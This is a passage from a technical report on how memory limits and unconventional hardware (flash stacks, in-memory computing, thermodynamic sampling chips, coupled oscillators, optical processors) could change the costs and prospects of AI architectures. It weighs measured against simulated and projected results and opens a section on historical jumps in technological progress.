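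| Text length (tokens) | Users served together | Data read per step | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1 | 71 GB | 112 | 112 |
| 4,000 | 32 | 112 GB | 72 | 2,290 |
| 4,000 | 128 | 236 GB | 34 | 4,330 |
| 128,000 | 1 | 113 GB | 71 | 71 |
| 128,000 | 32 | 1,443 GB | 5.5 | 177 |
| 128,000 | 128 | 5,561 GB | 1.4 | 184 |

With long texts, going from 32 to 128 users barely raises the total, because almost all the memory reads are for caches. The larger caches would not fit on one chip, so a real service would use several chips, which would also add bandwidth.

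Developers have already changed the transformer to reduce this load. GPT-3, a 2020 model with an older form of attention, would need a 618 GB cache for 128,000 tokens. Newer models use a smaller cache, either by sharing stored results among groups of attention heads or by compressing the results. Patel and Singh say hardware drove these changes, so the changes are another case of co-adaptation.

During training, the correct next token is already known at every position in the text, so the chip can process thousands of tokens in parallel and use each weight thousands of times per fetch. Arithmetic is then usually the limit, so cheaper memory would reduce the cost of running models more than the cost of training them. Reinforcement learning is a partial exception, because the model generates much of the text it learns from.

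### Memory on the chip or stacked on it

One way to read weights faster is to keep them all in on-chip memory (SRAM). Another is to stack ordinary memory chips (DRAM) directly on the processor, so that thousands of short vertical wires replace the limited number of connections along its edge.

Davies and colleagues, who work at NVIDIA, compared these options in a mathematical model. The last column is calculated from their capacities.

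| Memory | Bandwidth per unit (terabytes per second) | Capacity per unit | Units needed to hold 70 GB of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3 | 4 | 96 GB | 1 |
| HBM4 | 18 | 192 GB | 1 |
| DRAM stacked on the processor | 30 | 36 GB | 2 |
| SRAM only | 117 | 0.5 GB | 137 |
| SRAM on a wafer-sized chip | 2,250 | 11 GB | 7 |

The obstacle to using SRAM is its limited capacity. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, recall that Cerebras and Groq both built chips around SRAM about a decade ago, but language models became too large for the SRAM on those chips, and both companies had to add external DRAM.

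Spreading a model over many chips also adds communication time. In the calculations by Davies and colleagues, the chips exchange results three times per layer, and each exchange takes 1.5 microseconds when more than 16 chips share the work. For a Llama model with 70 billion weights and 80 layers, that adds up to 360 microseconds per token. Even with infinitely fast memory, the system could then produce no more than about 2,800 tokens per second for one user. Davies and colleagues calculate that 128 chips with HBM3 could already reach 2,100.

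The benefit is larger for bigger models. For a model with 405 billion weights, HBM3 systems levelled off at about 750 tokens per second per user, and memory with at least four times the bandwidth roughly tripled that speed. The SRAM designs were fast for a single user but inefficient at serving many. For a 70-billion-weight model with short texts, they were nearly ten times less cost-effective than DRAM when users could accept slower responses. Davies and colleagues conclude that reaching 10,000 tokens per second will take new algorithms as well as new chips.

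All these results come from a model that leaves out software delays like those that slowed the H100. NVIDIA sells chips that use DRAM, so the comparison needs independent confirmation.

Stacking faces a different obstacle, heat, because a stack has less surface area for cooling. Ma and Patterson, of Google, suggest running the arithmetic units slowly, since text generation needs little arithmetic. They estimate that placing those units at the base of an existing memory stack would leave bandwidth unchanged but cut power by a factor of two to three.

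Engineers can go further and put small processors inside the memory chips, a digital form of in-memory computing called processing in memory. Ma and Patterson estimate that this gives 5 to 10 times the usual bandwidth per watt, compared with 2 to 5 times for processors on a separate chip nearby. But each processor can reach only 32 to 64 megabytes, so programmers would have to split the 70 GB model into 1,100 to 2,200 pieces that rarely need to communicate. Patel and Singh consider processing in memory the most promising near-term response to the memory problem. Ma and Patterson prefer separate nearby chips for data centres, and Davies and colleagues found processing in memory uncompetitive for serving large models. Part of the disagreement may be about terms, because many papers use the same name for both arrangements.

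### High-bandwidth flash

Flash, the memory in phones and solid-state drives, stores far more data than DRAM in the same space. SanDisk has proposed stacking flash chips the way manufacturers stack DRAM to make high-bandwidth memory. *FLINT* and *FlashAccel*, two papers from 2026, propose ways of using such stacks to run language models.

Ma and Patterson give approximate figures for the two kinds of stack:

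| | High-bandwidth flash | HBM4 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 512 GB | 48 GB |
| Read bandwidth (GB per second) | 1,638 | 1,638 |
| Power | under 80 watts | 40 watts |
| Delay before data arrives | microseconds | 10–100 nanoseconds |
| Smallest read | 4,096 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Write endurance | low | high |

These are design estimates, not measurements. Flash cells also wear out with repeated writing. They can still hold weights, which don't change during inference, but they cannot hold the key-value cache, which changes with every token.

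Flash would add capacity without adding speed. A mixture-of-experts model with 700 billion weights, of which it uses 70 billion for each token, could fit in two flash stacks but would need 15 stacks of HBM4. The two flash stacks together read about 3.3 terabytes per second, enough to generate 47 tokens per second for one user, while the 15 HBM4 stacks could reach 351. Flash would make very large models cheaper to store, mainly for services that can tolerate slower output.

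### Weights fixed in circuitry

A designer could also build the weights permanently into the chip's circuits. The chip would never need to fetch a weight, and multiplying by a fixed number takes less circuitry than multiplying by an arbitrary one.

The key-value cache would still need ordinary memory, which limits the gain. If reading weights took no time in the example above, one user with a 4,000-token text would get answers at most 55 times as fast. The limit would fall to 2.6 times with a 128,000-token text, and to 1.4 times for 128 users with short texts. These limits are calculated from the example, not measured on a working chip, and apply to any technology that speeds up only the reading of weights.

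The main obstacle to a chip with fixed weights is that it runs only one model, which may be outdated before the chip is ready. Every weight also takes up space on the chip. A company would risk building one only for a design it already trusted, so these chips are more likely to reinforce the transformer's position than to help a rival architecture.

### Analogue in-memory computing

Analogue in-memory computing uses a grid of memory cells to multiply a whole matrix by a vector in one step, without moving the weights. Each cell stores a weight as its conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through it. The chip applies the inputs as voltages along the rows. By Ohm's law, the current through each cell equals voltage times conductance, and the currents from all the cells in a column add up in a shared wire.

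In theory, this suits single-user text generation very well. Xu, Banerjee and Gupta (2025), in *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks*, describe costs that can cancel the energy savings:

- Converters have to turn digital inputs into voltages and the resulting currents back into digital numbers.
- The cells are imperfect, so the chip needs calibration.
- The grid speeds up only multiplication by stored weights, so softmax and reading the key-value cache remain as digital work.

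The last item matters most for transformers because attention multiplies by numbers that change with each token, and the chip would have to keep rewriting its cells to hold them. A network with fixed weights and a small state would suit the grid better.

### The Peking University memristor chip

In July 2026, Peking University announced an in-memory chip that it said was up to 478 times as fast as a GPU. *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026), published in *Science*, is the primary paper on the chip. A memristor is a component whose resistance depends on its past. In a phase-change memristor, the resistance is set by changing a material's structure.

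The task was to reconstruct the folded surface of the brain's cortex as a three-dimensional mesh. A neural dynamical system starts with a simple shape and deforms it in many small steps. At each step, a neural network calculates how the surface should move, and the program checks the error and adjusts the size of the next step. The conductance of phase-change cells drifts over time. This is normally a defect, but the researchers controlled the drift and used it in the calculation.

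| Comparison | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Complete task, compared with an NVIDIA A100 | 50 to 478 times as fast |
| Core calculation, compared with other specialised chips | 3.8 to 36 times as fast, with 12 to 25 times less power |

The figure of 478 is the top of the range, and the GPU comparison is based partly on simulation (the abstract cites "hardware measurements and simulations"). The A100 dates from 2020. The task is probably also poorly suited to GPUs, because each step has to wait for the one before it.

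The researchers made a physical chip whose main memory arrays cover 0.28 square millimetres and use an old 40 nm process, so the speed did not come from newer transistors. The title of Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world’s first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) refers to speed on a millisecond scale, not to intelligence.

This is good evidence that unsuitable hardware can make an unusual kind of network far less efficient. We can infer little from it about language models, which need billions of weights and would raise the problems of capacity and conversion described above. It also doesn't show that neural dynamical systems could do a transformer's work with a similar number of operations.

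The university also publicised a different analogue chip in October 2025. Its claimed speed, 1,000 times that of top digital processors such as the H100, depended on "future improvements".

### What cheap memory would favour

Large memory capacity favours networks that store a lot of information but read only a little of it for each token, while high bandwidth favours networks that constantly reread or rewrite their memory. A new technology may provide one without the other, as flash provides capacity without high bandwidth.

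Neither has become cheap for AI chips. According to Ma and Patterson, the price of high-bandwidth memory per gigabyte rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, while ordinary DDR4 memory fell to about half its 2022 price by 2025. All memory prices then jumped in 2026. Patel and Singh cite an International Energy Agency forecast that the shortage of high-bandwidth memory will last until at least the end of 2027.

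### Memory layers and lookup tables

A memory layer gives a network a large trainable table of keys and values. For each token, the network produces a list of numbers called a query, finds the keys most similar to it and combines their values. *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024) describes replacing the feed-forward step in some layers with tables of several million entries. The table can grow without much extra arithmetic, because each token uses only a few entries.

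*Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) showed that the idea worked on GPUs. A 12-layer transformer with one memory layer outperformed a 24-layer transformer and ran twice as fast. Searching the memory table was quick because each key combined two halves, so 1,000 versions of each half gave a million keys.

DeepSeek's Engram is simpler, because it doesn't search at all. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, start from the observation that transformers spend several layers recognising common phrases. In one earlier study of the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales", the first layers represented only the country Wales, and the person appeared at about the sixth layer. Engram looks up such phrases directly:

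1. Take the last two or three tokens of the text.
2. Use a fixed formula, called a hash function, to turn them into positions in a table.
3. Fetch the numbers stored at those positions.
4. Compare them with the network's current state, and reduce their influence if they do not fit the context.
5. Add the result to the signal passing through the network.

Cheng and colleagues compared four models, each using 3.8 billion weights per token and trained on 262 billion tokens. They reduced the selectable experts in each layer from 72 to 55 so that adding the lookup table would not enlarge the model. The last four rows of the table are test scores in percent.

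| | Dense | Mixture of experts | Engram, same size | Engram, larger table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total weights (billions) | 4.1 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 39.5 |
| Weights in lookup table (billions) | 0 | 0 | 5.7 | 18.5 |
| Loss on held-out text | 1.768 | 1.634 | 1.622 | 1.610 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 48.6 | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| Varied reasoning (BBH) | 42.8 | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 26.8 | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |
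| Mathematics (MATH) | 15.2 | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

The lookup table improved every score at equal size and equal compute. But adding it to a mixture of experts lowered the loss by only 0.012, compared with 0.134 for changing from a dense network to a mixture of experts. Engram matched the fully trained mixture of experts after 46,000 training steps instead of 50,000, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.1. After 41,000 steps, it predicted tokens in long texts about as well as the fully trained mixture of experts, a gain of about 1.2.

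Loss may understate Engram's benefit. When the two models had equal loss, Engram was much better at finding several pieces of information in a long text, scoring 97.0% against the baseline's 84.2%. Cheng and colleagues think the table frees the early layers and attention for harder work. Engram's fifth layer most resembled the baseline's twelfth. With the table switched off, Engram kept 29 to 44% of its scores on factual questions but 81 to 93% on reading comprehension.

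The lookup table could not replace the experts. In smaller experiments, loss was lowest when the table got 20 to 25% of the weights that are idle for any given token, and rose when it got much more. Enlarging the table without changing the rest of the network kept lowering the loss, up to about 13 billion added weights.

Making the smaller table 3.2 times as large, at 18.5 billion weights, lowered the loss by 0.012. If that trend continued far beyond the tested range, making it 1,000 times as large would lower the loss by about 0.07, roughly half the improvement from mixture of experts. At one byte per weight, 12 flash stacks could hold the enlarged table. The loss estimate is speculative because most entries would be for rare phrases and so would get little training.

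Flash would also need careful programming. If Engram's 16 lookups each retrieve an equal share of its 1,280 numbers, each lookup needs 160 bytes at 16-bit precision. Flash reads at least 4,096 bytes at a time, so the chip would discard about 96% of what it read. Keeping common phrases in faster memory would reduce the waste.

Engram doesn't depend on new memory hardware. The table positions of the entries it uses depend only on the text, so the computer can start fetching them before the network uses them. Cheng and colleagues put a table with 100 billion weights in a server's ordinary memory and measured the speed of two models on an NVIDIA H800. Output speed fell by only 1.9% and 2.8%. The slowdown on current hardware is therefore close to zero, though the test didn't measure quality.

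Other developers have taken up the approach. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) studies similar tables that use Engram's method of checking entries against the context. *Tensorizing Engram* (2026) reports that more lookups per phrase help only modestly, while letting related phrases share information lowers the loss more consistently. Better algorithms may therefore matter more here than larger memories.

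### Experts, recurrent state and changing weights

Cheap memory capacity would also allow more and smaller experts, since experts take up memory even when idle. Ma and Patterson expect flash to make much larger mixture-of-experts models affordable, which would extend the architecture already in use.

Recurrent networks, by contrast, have an advantage when memory is scarce, because their state has a fixed size. In the example with 32 users and 128,000-token texts, replacing all attention with a small recurrent state would cut the data read per step from 1,443 GB to just over 70 GB, about a 20-fold reduction. A hybrid that kept a quarter of its attention layers would need about 413 GB, or 3.5 times less than the original. Both savings are available on today's GPUs, and cheaper bandwidth would make them less valuable. New memory would help recurrent networks mainly in training nonlinear designs.

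Networks whose weights change during use depend more on new hardware. Such a network would store what it learns from a text by adjusting some of its weights, so each user would need a separate copy of those weights. The chip could no longer fetch them once for everyone, which would remove the main advantage of serving users together. If 1% of the 70 billion weights changed, each user would add 0.7 GB of reads and 0.7 GB of writes per token. That is about as much traffic as the key-value cache of a 4,000-token text, but it would not grow as the text got longer.

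This design also rules out some candidate memories. At 100 tokens per second, a cell that changes with every token is written 8.6 million times a day, far too often for flash, and weights built into circuits cannot change at all. Fast DRAM stacked on the processor would suit the design better. It would make each update more efficient, but only an equal-compute comparison like the one for Engram could show whether the updates make the network learn better.

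## Simulations: chips that would compute with noise, oscillators or light

The largest efficiency claims for new hardware concern chips that replace digital arithmetic with physical processes. One company estimates a 10,000-fold energy saving and another has a goal of 1,000-fold, while skipping zeros leaves a factor of about 3. Both companies were describing complete chips that did not yet exist. In this section, measured figures come from a physical device, simulated figures come from software that imitates the device on an ordinary computer, and projected figures are calculations of what an unbuilt device would do. All the image-quality scores below for noise-based and oscillator designs are simulated, and all the energy savings are projected.

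### Extropic's denoising model

Extropic, a start-up, designs chips that draw random samples from a probability distribution. It calls them thermodynamic sampling units in *TSU 101* (2025). The main technical account is *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (2025), by Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues, all but one of whom work at Extropic. *npj Unconventional Computing* published the study in 2026, and The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Propose Thermodynamic Computing Architecture That Could Dramatically Reduce AI Energy Use* reports the same 10,000-fold estimate from the published version.

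The design starts from an energy-based model, which gives every possible image x a score E(x), called its energy, that is unrelated to electrical energy. The probability of an image is proportional to e^(−E(x)), so images with lower energy are more likely. Training lowers the energy of images that resemble the data. To generate an image, the sampler makes many small random changes that tend to reduce the energy.

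A single model of this kind is slow to sample. If it has learned both shoes and shirts, each has its own valley of low energy, with a high barrier between them. The sampler's chance of taking a step uphill falls exponentially with the height of the step. The better the model fits its data, the longer the sampler tends to stay stuck in one valley.

Extropic's solution borrows from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in steps. A denoising thermodynamic model is a chain of energy-based models:

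1. For training, a program adds noise to real images over several steps until only random bits remain.
2. A separate energy-based model learns to undo each step. One part of its energy keeps the output close to the noisy input, and the other favours realistic images.
3. To generate an image, the chip starts with random bits and passes them through the models in reverse order.

Each model makes only a small correction, so its valleys stay shallow enough to sample quickly.

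The models are Boltzmann machines, networks whose nodes each take the value +1 or −1. The sampler repeatedly updates each node, choosing +1 with probability

P(xᵢ = +1) = σ(2β(Σⱼ Jᵢⱼxⱼ + hᵢ))

where Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between nodes i and j, hᵢ is the node's own bias, β sets how strongly nodes respond to one another, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability.

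A GPU would calculate the sum, apply σ, generate a random number and compare it with the result. In Extropic's design, resistors add up the signals from neighbouring nodes, and the resulting voltage controls how often a naturally noisy transistor circuit outputs a 1. The nodes form a 70 × 70 grid. Most have 12 connections, all to nearby nodes, so signals travel only short distances. Half the nodes update at once, then the other half.

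### Where the factor of 10,000 comes from

The energy per image is the number of steps, times the rounds of updates per step, times the nodes, times the energy of one node update. For the eight-step model, Jelinčič and colleagues' figures give

8 × 250 × 4,900 × 2 fJ ≈ 20 nanojoules

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit's response to the control voltage | S-shaped, as the formula requires | Measured |
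| Time for the circuit to produce a fresh random bit | about 100 nanoseconds | Measured |
| Effect of manufacturing differences on the circuit | still works reliably | Simulated |
| Image quality | similar to GPU models | Simulated |
| Energy per node update | about 2 fJ | Projected, partly from circuit data |
| Energy per image | about 20 nanojoules | Projected |
| Saving compared with a GPU | about 10,000-fold | Projected |

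The researchers tested on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with every pixel binarised to black or white. They scored image quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images after a neural network has processed both. Lower scores are better.

Jelinčič and colleagues say their calculation almost certainly underestimates the energy a complete device would use, but that such estimates are usually within a factor of 10 of the figure for a detailed design. A tenfold underestimate would still leave a 1,000-fold saving.

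The GPU estimate is also uncertain. The team calculated the GPU's energy from the A100's peak rate for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Its peak rate for 16-bit matrix multiplication is 16 times as high, so a model designed to use the matrix units could need less energy than calculated. But real GPUs do not reach their peak rates. When the team measured one kind of conventional generator, it used roughly 1.5 to 4 times the calculated energy.

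The saving seems to come almost entirely from the chip rather than from Extropic's model. The team estimates that simulating the model's Boltzmann machines on a GPU takes about 100,000 nanojoules per image, similar to a small conventional image generator. The proposed chip would do the same work with about 5,000 times less energy.

The chip would save much less silicon than energy. Extropic estimates that a million nodes would fit on a 6 mm by 6 mm chip, enough for 20 copies of its largest model. With separate circuits for each step, each copy could finish an image every 50 microseconds, so the chip would make about 400,000 images per second. The 10,000-fold claim implies that a GPU uses 0.2 millijoules per image, so an A100 drawing 400 watts would make about 2 million per second. The A100 is about 23 times as large, so for the same area of silicon, Extropic's chip would make fewer than five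 times as many images.

This calculation is rough, and Jelinčič and colleagues think a better circuit could run much faster. But the calculation matters because electricity is a small part of the cost of AI hardware. In UC Santa Barbara's *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits*, Kerem Çamsarı, who co-founded a start-up in the same field, says the main question is whether random hardware can beat conventional machines on cost and speed for the tasks it suits.

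### What happens on harder images

The saving is much smaller for colour images. For CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten categories, Jelinčič and colleagues used a small conventional neural network to translate between pictures and bits, and their model worked on the bits. Together, the two matched a conventional generator whose neural network was ten times as large. They estimate that the whole system would use about ten times less energy. The saving is limited because the small network still has to run on ordinary hardware.

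They call this a first attempt, and better training might shrink the conventional part further. But the estimate fell from 10,000-fold on one of the simplest image tests in machine learning to 10-fold on another.

Enlarging the Boltzmann machines also has limits. Adding nodes without adding connections could make the images worse, and wider models needed more rounds of updates. Jelinčič and colleagues see no good reason to expect a wiring pattern convenient for a chip to match the structure of complex data.

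Extropic's method did less well in a competitor's test. In *Generative Models on Analog Hardware with Dynamics*, Wang (2026) reran it on greyscale images, using three bits per pixel and four steps. It scored 107.8 on handwritten digits and 112.8 on Fashion-MNIST, while Wang's own oscillator design scored 27.6 and 80.8 with a similar number of weights (lower scores are better). Wang's co-author, Sara Achour, also co-founded Unconventional AI, which develops oscillator computers. The test used fewer steps than Extropic's best model, so it may understate what the method can do.

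### Un-0 and coupled oscillators

An oscillator is anything that repeats a cycle, such as a metronome or a circuit whose voltage rises and falls. Its phase is its position in the cycle, measured as an angle. Connected oscillators influence one another's timing, and a computer can use their phases to represent data.

Computing with oscillators is an old idea. Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Computing with Coupled Oscillator Networks*, recall that John von Neumann proposed using phases to represent bits, and that Japanese engineers built the MUSASINO-1, a computer based on a similar principle, in 1957. According to the paper, digital electronics then became dominant partly because manufacturing steadily improved and partly because a digital program does not depend on the physical device that runs it.

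Unconventional AI released its first model, Un-0, in June 2026. The standard description of its oscillators is the Kuramoto equation:

dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Kᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Here θᵢ is the phase of oscillator i, ωᵢ is its natural speed, and Kᵢⱼ is how strongly oscillator j pulls on it. If Kᵢⱼ is positive and oscillator j is a quarter of a cycle ahead, the sine is 1 and oscillator i speeds up. Once they are in step, the sine is 0 and the pull stops. A negative Kᵢⱼ pushes them apart. Training is mostly a matter of choosing the values of K.

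The model card for Unconventional AI's *Un-0* and Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient* describe how it makes an image:

1. The main group of oscillators starts at random phases.
2. A smaller group, set to a pattern for the chosen category (trains, for example), pulls on the main group.
3. The oscillators run for a fixed time, and the program records their phases.
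4. A conventional neural network called a decoder turns the phases into pixels.

The next table lists the scores Live Science reports, all from software running on ordinary computers. Each number in the couplings column is the square of the number of oscillators.

| Test | Oscillators | Couplings | FID (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 1 million | 11.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 17 million | 8.76 |
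| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | 6,656 | 44 million | 8.41 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | 16,384 | 268 million | 6.74 |

The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model, built on an oscillator architecture* compares these results with state-of-the-art systems such as Stable Diffusion. The company more modestly compares Un-0 with well-known image generators as they first appeared, and says that conventional generators still produce better images and use their weights more efficiently.

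The 1,000-fold energy saving is a goal that founder Naveen Rao said the approach could ultimately achieve. In June 2026 the company had no chip and had given no date for commercial hardware. Un-0 does show that a network of simulated oscillators can learn to generate recognisable colour images.

### The cost of connecting everything

The main objection to Un-0 is the number of couplings. If every oscillator can influence every other, doubling the oscillators quadruples the couplings, and a physical chip needs a circuit and a wire for each coupling.

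Ordinary neural networks have a similar problem, because doubling the width of a dense layer also quadruples its weights. But a digital chip can keep the weights in compact memory and send them through the same multipliers in turn, while an oscillator chip needs all its couplings in place at once. This is less of a problem for making larger images, because an image doesn't need a separate oscillator for each colour value. Un-0's smallest version makes an image with 3,072 colour values from 1,024 oscillators.

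Couplings take up a lot of space on existing chips. Wang compares two chips made by the same process, each with an area of 1.44 square millimetres. The one that connects only neighbours has 560 oscillators, and the one that connects every pair has 30. In another chip, with only local connections, the oscillators take up less than 5% of the area.

Wang therefore proposes giving each oscillator only 24 connections, and projects the energy use from the measured power of a real chip with 1,440 oscillators. In *Conditional Dynamical Systems for Image Generation*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead simulated the circuits of a fully connected Ising machine, a device that settles into low-energy arrangements of many linked elements. Their design stores its state as voltages.

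| Design | Nodes | Connections per node | Projected energy per image, without decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's sparse oscillators | 3,136 | 24 | 23 microjoules |
| Same, fully connected | 3,136 | 3,135 | 2,500 microjoules |
| Wang's formula at a larger size | 4,096 | 4,095 | 4,200 microjoules |
| Wang's formula at Un-0's largest size | 16,384 | 16,383 | 68,000 microjoules |
| Sun and colleagues' Ising machine | 4,096 | 4,095 | 0.11 microjoules |

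Wang cites estimates of 7,000 to 79,000 microjoules per image for digital generators. The sparse design would use at least 300 times less energy, but a fully connected design as large as the biggest Un-0 would save little or nothing. That comparison is rough, because it assumes the same running time at every size and the digital figures may apply to different images.

For fully connected networks of 4,096 nodes, the two projections differ by a factor of nearly 40,000. Wang assumes that the oscillators run for 10 microseconds, while Sun and colleagues expect their circuit to settle in less than 0.1 microseconds and draw far less power. Because the projections differ so much, neither is a sound basis for forecasting a 1,000-fold saving.

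Sparse connections avoid the quadratic growth but limit what the network can represent. Wang partly compensated by adding oscillators that do not represent pixels and by changing the couplings three times during each run. The score on handwritten digits worsened from 27.6 to 43.0 without the extra oscillators, and to 62.7 with fixed couplings.

### How much of the work the oscillators do

A decoder can hide how little the physical part contributes. Sun and colleagues tested this by removing the oscillators from their 4,096-node model and training the decoder on random numbers shifted by a learned amount for each category. The table gives average scores on CIFAR-10.

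| Version | Oscillators | Ising machine |
|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 5.41 | 6.53 |
| Random couplings, not trained | 10.02 | 13.96 |
| Decoder alone | 10.14 | 18.19 |

The trained couplings clearly help. But the oscillator model's decoder scored 10.14 by itself, better than the 11.16 that Sun and colleagues list for Un-0 with 1,024 oscillators. The two models had different decoders and training methods, so we can't tell from this comparison how much Un-0's oscillators contribute. Still, a good image score is weak evidence that the physical part contributes unless the developers also test the decoder alone.

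The decoder also uses most of the energy. Sun and colleagues project 5.9 microjoules per image for their complete system, with the decoder on a special in-memory chip. The Ising machine accounts for less than 2% of that, so even one that used no energy would reduce the total by less than 2%. With the decoder on a GPU, the projected total rises to millijoules. That is still less than most of the generators they measured used on an NVIDIA L40S GPU, but much of the remaining saving comes from the small decoder, which conventional designs could also try to use.

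### Optical chips would help the transformer

Neurophos, another start-up, is developing an optical processor that multiplies matrices, the operation transformers already rely on. In a typical optical multiplier, the brightness of a light beam represents an input, and the amount a modulator dims the beam represents a weight. A detector adds up the light from many beams to complete one row of the multiplication. Neurophos aims to fit many more modulators on a chip by making them from metasurfaces, materials with patterns smaller than the wavelength of light.

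The benefit depends on reusing weights. Once the modulators hold a set of weights, light can carry many inputs through them very quickly, but the chip still has to fetch new weights from memory and convert signals between digital and optical form. Such a chip would therefore suit training models and serving many users at once, which GPUs also do well. It would help less with generating text for one user.

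Sun and colleagues observe that most unconventional hardware for machine learning performs selected operations in a network that keeps its GPU-oriented design. This makes adoption easier because developers can keep their existing models.

A successful optical chip would make it harder for a neglected architecture to compete. Suppose a design has a hardware penalty of 20 on a GPU, and an optical chip makes matrix multiplication five times more efficient without helping the design. Its penalty relative to the transformer would rise to 100, so it could compete only if it needed less than a hundredth as many operations. Light is not inherently better suited to matrix multiplication, though, and engineers have also used lasers to build coupled oscillators.

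### Training devices that are all slightly different

Analogue chips also don't reproduce copied weights exactly. A coupling set to 0.50 might act like 0.48 on one chip and 0.53 on the next, and a network has millions of couplings.

All the noise-based and oscillator models above learned in simulation. Wang's program, for example, calculates how the oscillators move over 80 short time steps, then works backwards through the calculation to compute how each coupling affected the image. A physical chip cannot run backwards in this way. Wang got better results by scoring only the final image than by using the usual training method for such generators, which failed because it prescribes a path from noise to image that the oscillators' fixed physics cannot follow.

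The simulations include some imperfections. With 4-bit couplings and slight noise, Wang's score on handwritten digits rose only from 27.6 to 29.1, but four times as much noise raised it to 54.5. This noise varies randomly during each run, unlike the error from a coupling that is permanently too strong on one chip. Jelinčič and colleagues simulated permanent differences between chips, but only for the random-bit circuit, not for a complete trained model.

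Equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2017, would let a device learn from its own behaviour. It applies to networks that settle into a low-energy state:

1. Hold the input fixed, let the network settle, and record the state s.
2. Push the outputs slightly towards the correct answer, let the network settle again, and record the new state s′.
3. Change each connection in proportion to the difference between the two states:

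ΔWᵢⱼ ∝ (sᵢ′sⱼ′ − sᵢsⱼ) / ε

where ε is the strength of the push. As the push becomes very small, this gives the same change as gradient descent. Each connection needs information only from the two nodes it joins. If a coupling is too strong, that error affects both recorded states, so training can compensate for it.

A weak push produces a small difference that noise can hide, while a strong push makes the result less accurate. The basic method also requires every connection to be equally strong in both directions. The models by Sun and colleagues meet this condition in theory, but Un-0 uses one-way connections to select a category. Wang got better images when the two directions could differ, with a score of 27.6 instead of 38.4 (lower is better). The easiest networks to train on a device may therefore not be the best ones.

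Even if on-device training works, the trained network may be impossible to copy. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton calls this "mortal computation", because what the network has learned is lost when its hardware fails. He suggested in 2022 that running very large networks on a few watts might require it.

That drawback would be serious for a company serving millions of users, which can now train a model once and copy the weights to 100,000 chips. It can also speed up training by giving identical copies different data and averaging what they learn, which doesn't work if the same weight has a different effect on each chip. The company could train a new device to imitate an old one's answers, a process called distillation, but it would have to do this for every device.

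As a compromise, engineers could calibrate each chip by measuring its errors and correcting the weights before loading them, or by training it briefly after copying the weights. Sun and colleagues assume that their couplings need calibrating only once. If a short adjustment isn't enough, new hardware could lower the cost of each answer but make deployment slow and expensive, and a sudden gain across the industry would be much less likely.

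### What a convincing test would need

None of these image tests shows that a design could replace a transformer. A convincing test would use language, with the same text and loss measure as the equal-compute experiments. As a possible starting point, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti describe how synchronising oscillators could carry out attention, with a query falling into step with the keys that match it. But attention is only one part of a language model, which also has to store a lot of knowledge in its weights.

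The baseline should be the best digital model for the task, running on a current GPU with low-precision arithmetic and processing many requests together. Developers should also run their own model on the GPU to separate the architecture's benefit from the chip's. If their design includes a decoder, they also need to compare it against the decoder alone.

Energy measurements should cover the complete system, including memory, signal conversion, cooling and any conventional network. The Loihi 2 team's estimate from a single block was too low by a factor of almost seven, even though it came from a real chip. The Next Web reports that Unconventional AI intends to sell answers from its own systems instead of selling chips. Customers could then compare prices, but only the company would know how much electricity each answer takes. The number of answers each chip produces per second also matters,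 because an efficient but slow chip could cost more overall.

Finally, the test should cover several network sizes. According to Sun and colleagues' figures, doubling Un-0 from 1,024 to 2,048 oscillators improved its CIFAR-10 score by 1.78, but the next doubling improved the score by only 0.52. Their own oscillator model improved by 2.60 and then 2.89. Three sizes are too few to show which pattern would continue, and the largest of these networks has about 19 million weights. A 1,000-fold energy saving at 20 million weights would shrink to 125-fold at 20 billion if it halved with every tenfold increase in size, and to 8-fold if it fell fivefold each time.

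## The historical record: what earlier changes of hardware and architecture did to progress

A change of hardware has helped AI jump ahead at least once. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet, trained on GPUs, put image recognition three to six years ahead of its trend. Since then, developers have mostly adapted their designs to the GPUs they already had, and most of the gains they measured were less than tenfold.

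### How AI Impacts looked for jumps

AI Impacts studied 38 trends in 21 areas of technology, from bridges to explosives. Its researchers chose areas where they expected to find jumps, using their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public. According to Discover Magazine, they offered $50 to $500 for strong examples.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found 88 jumps equal to at least 10 years of progress at the earlier rate, spread over 20 of the 38 trends it examined. Many of those trends were so noisy or sparse that a jump of that size meant little, so the researchers also judged whether each one clearly broke with the past. Ten events passed that test and were worth at least 100 years of earlier progress. The paper also discusses what might have caused them.

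| Event | What jumped | Years of progress | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 | Start of a century of rapid pyramid building |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of short messages | 2,085 | Cable replaced ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of short messages | 1,335 | First cable had failed after a month |
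| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Army wanted range more than accuracy |
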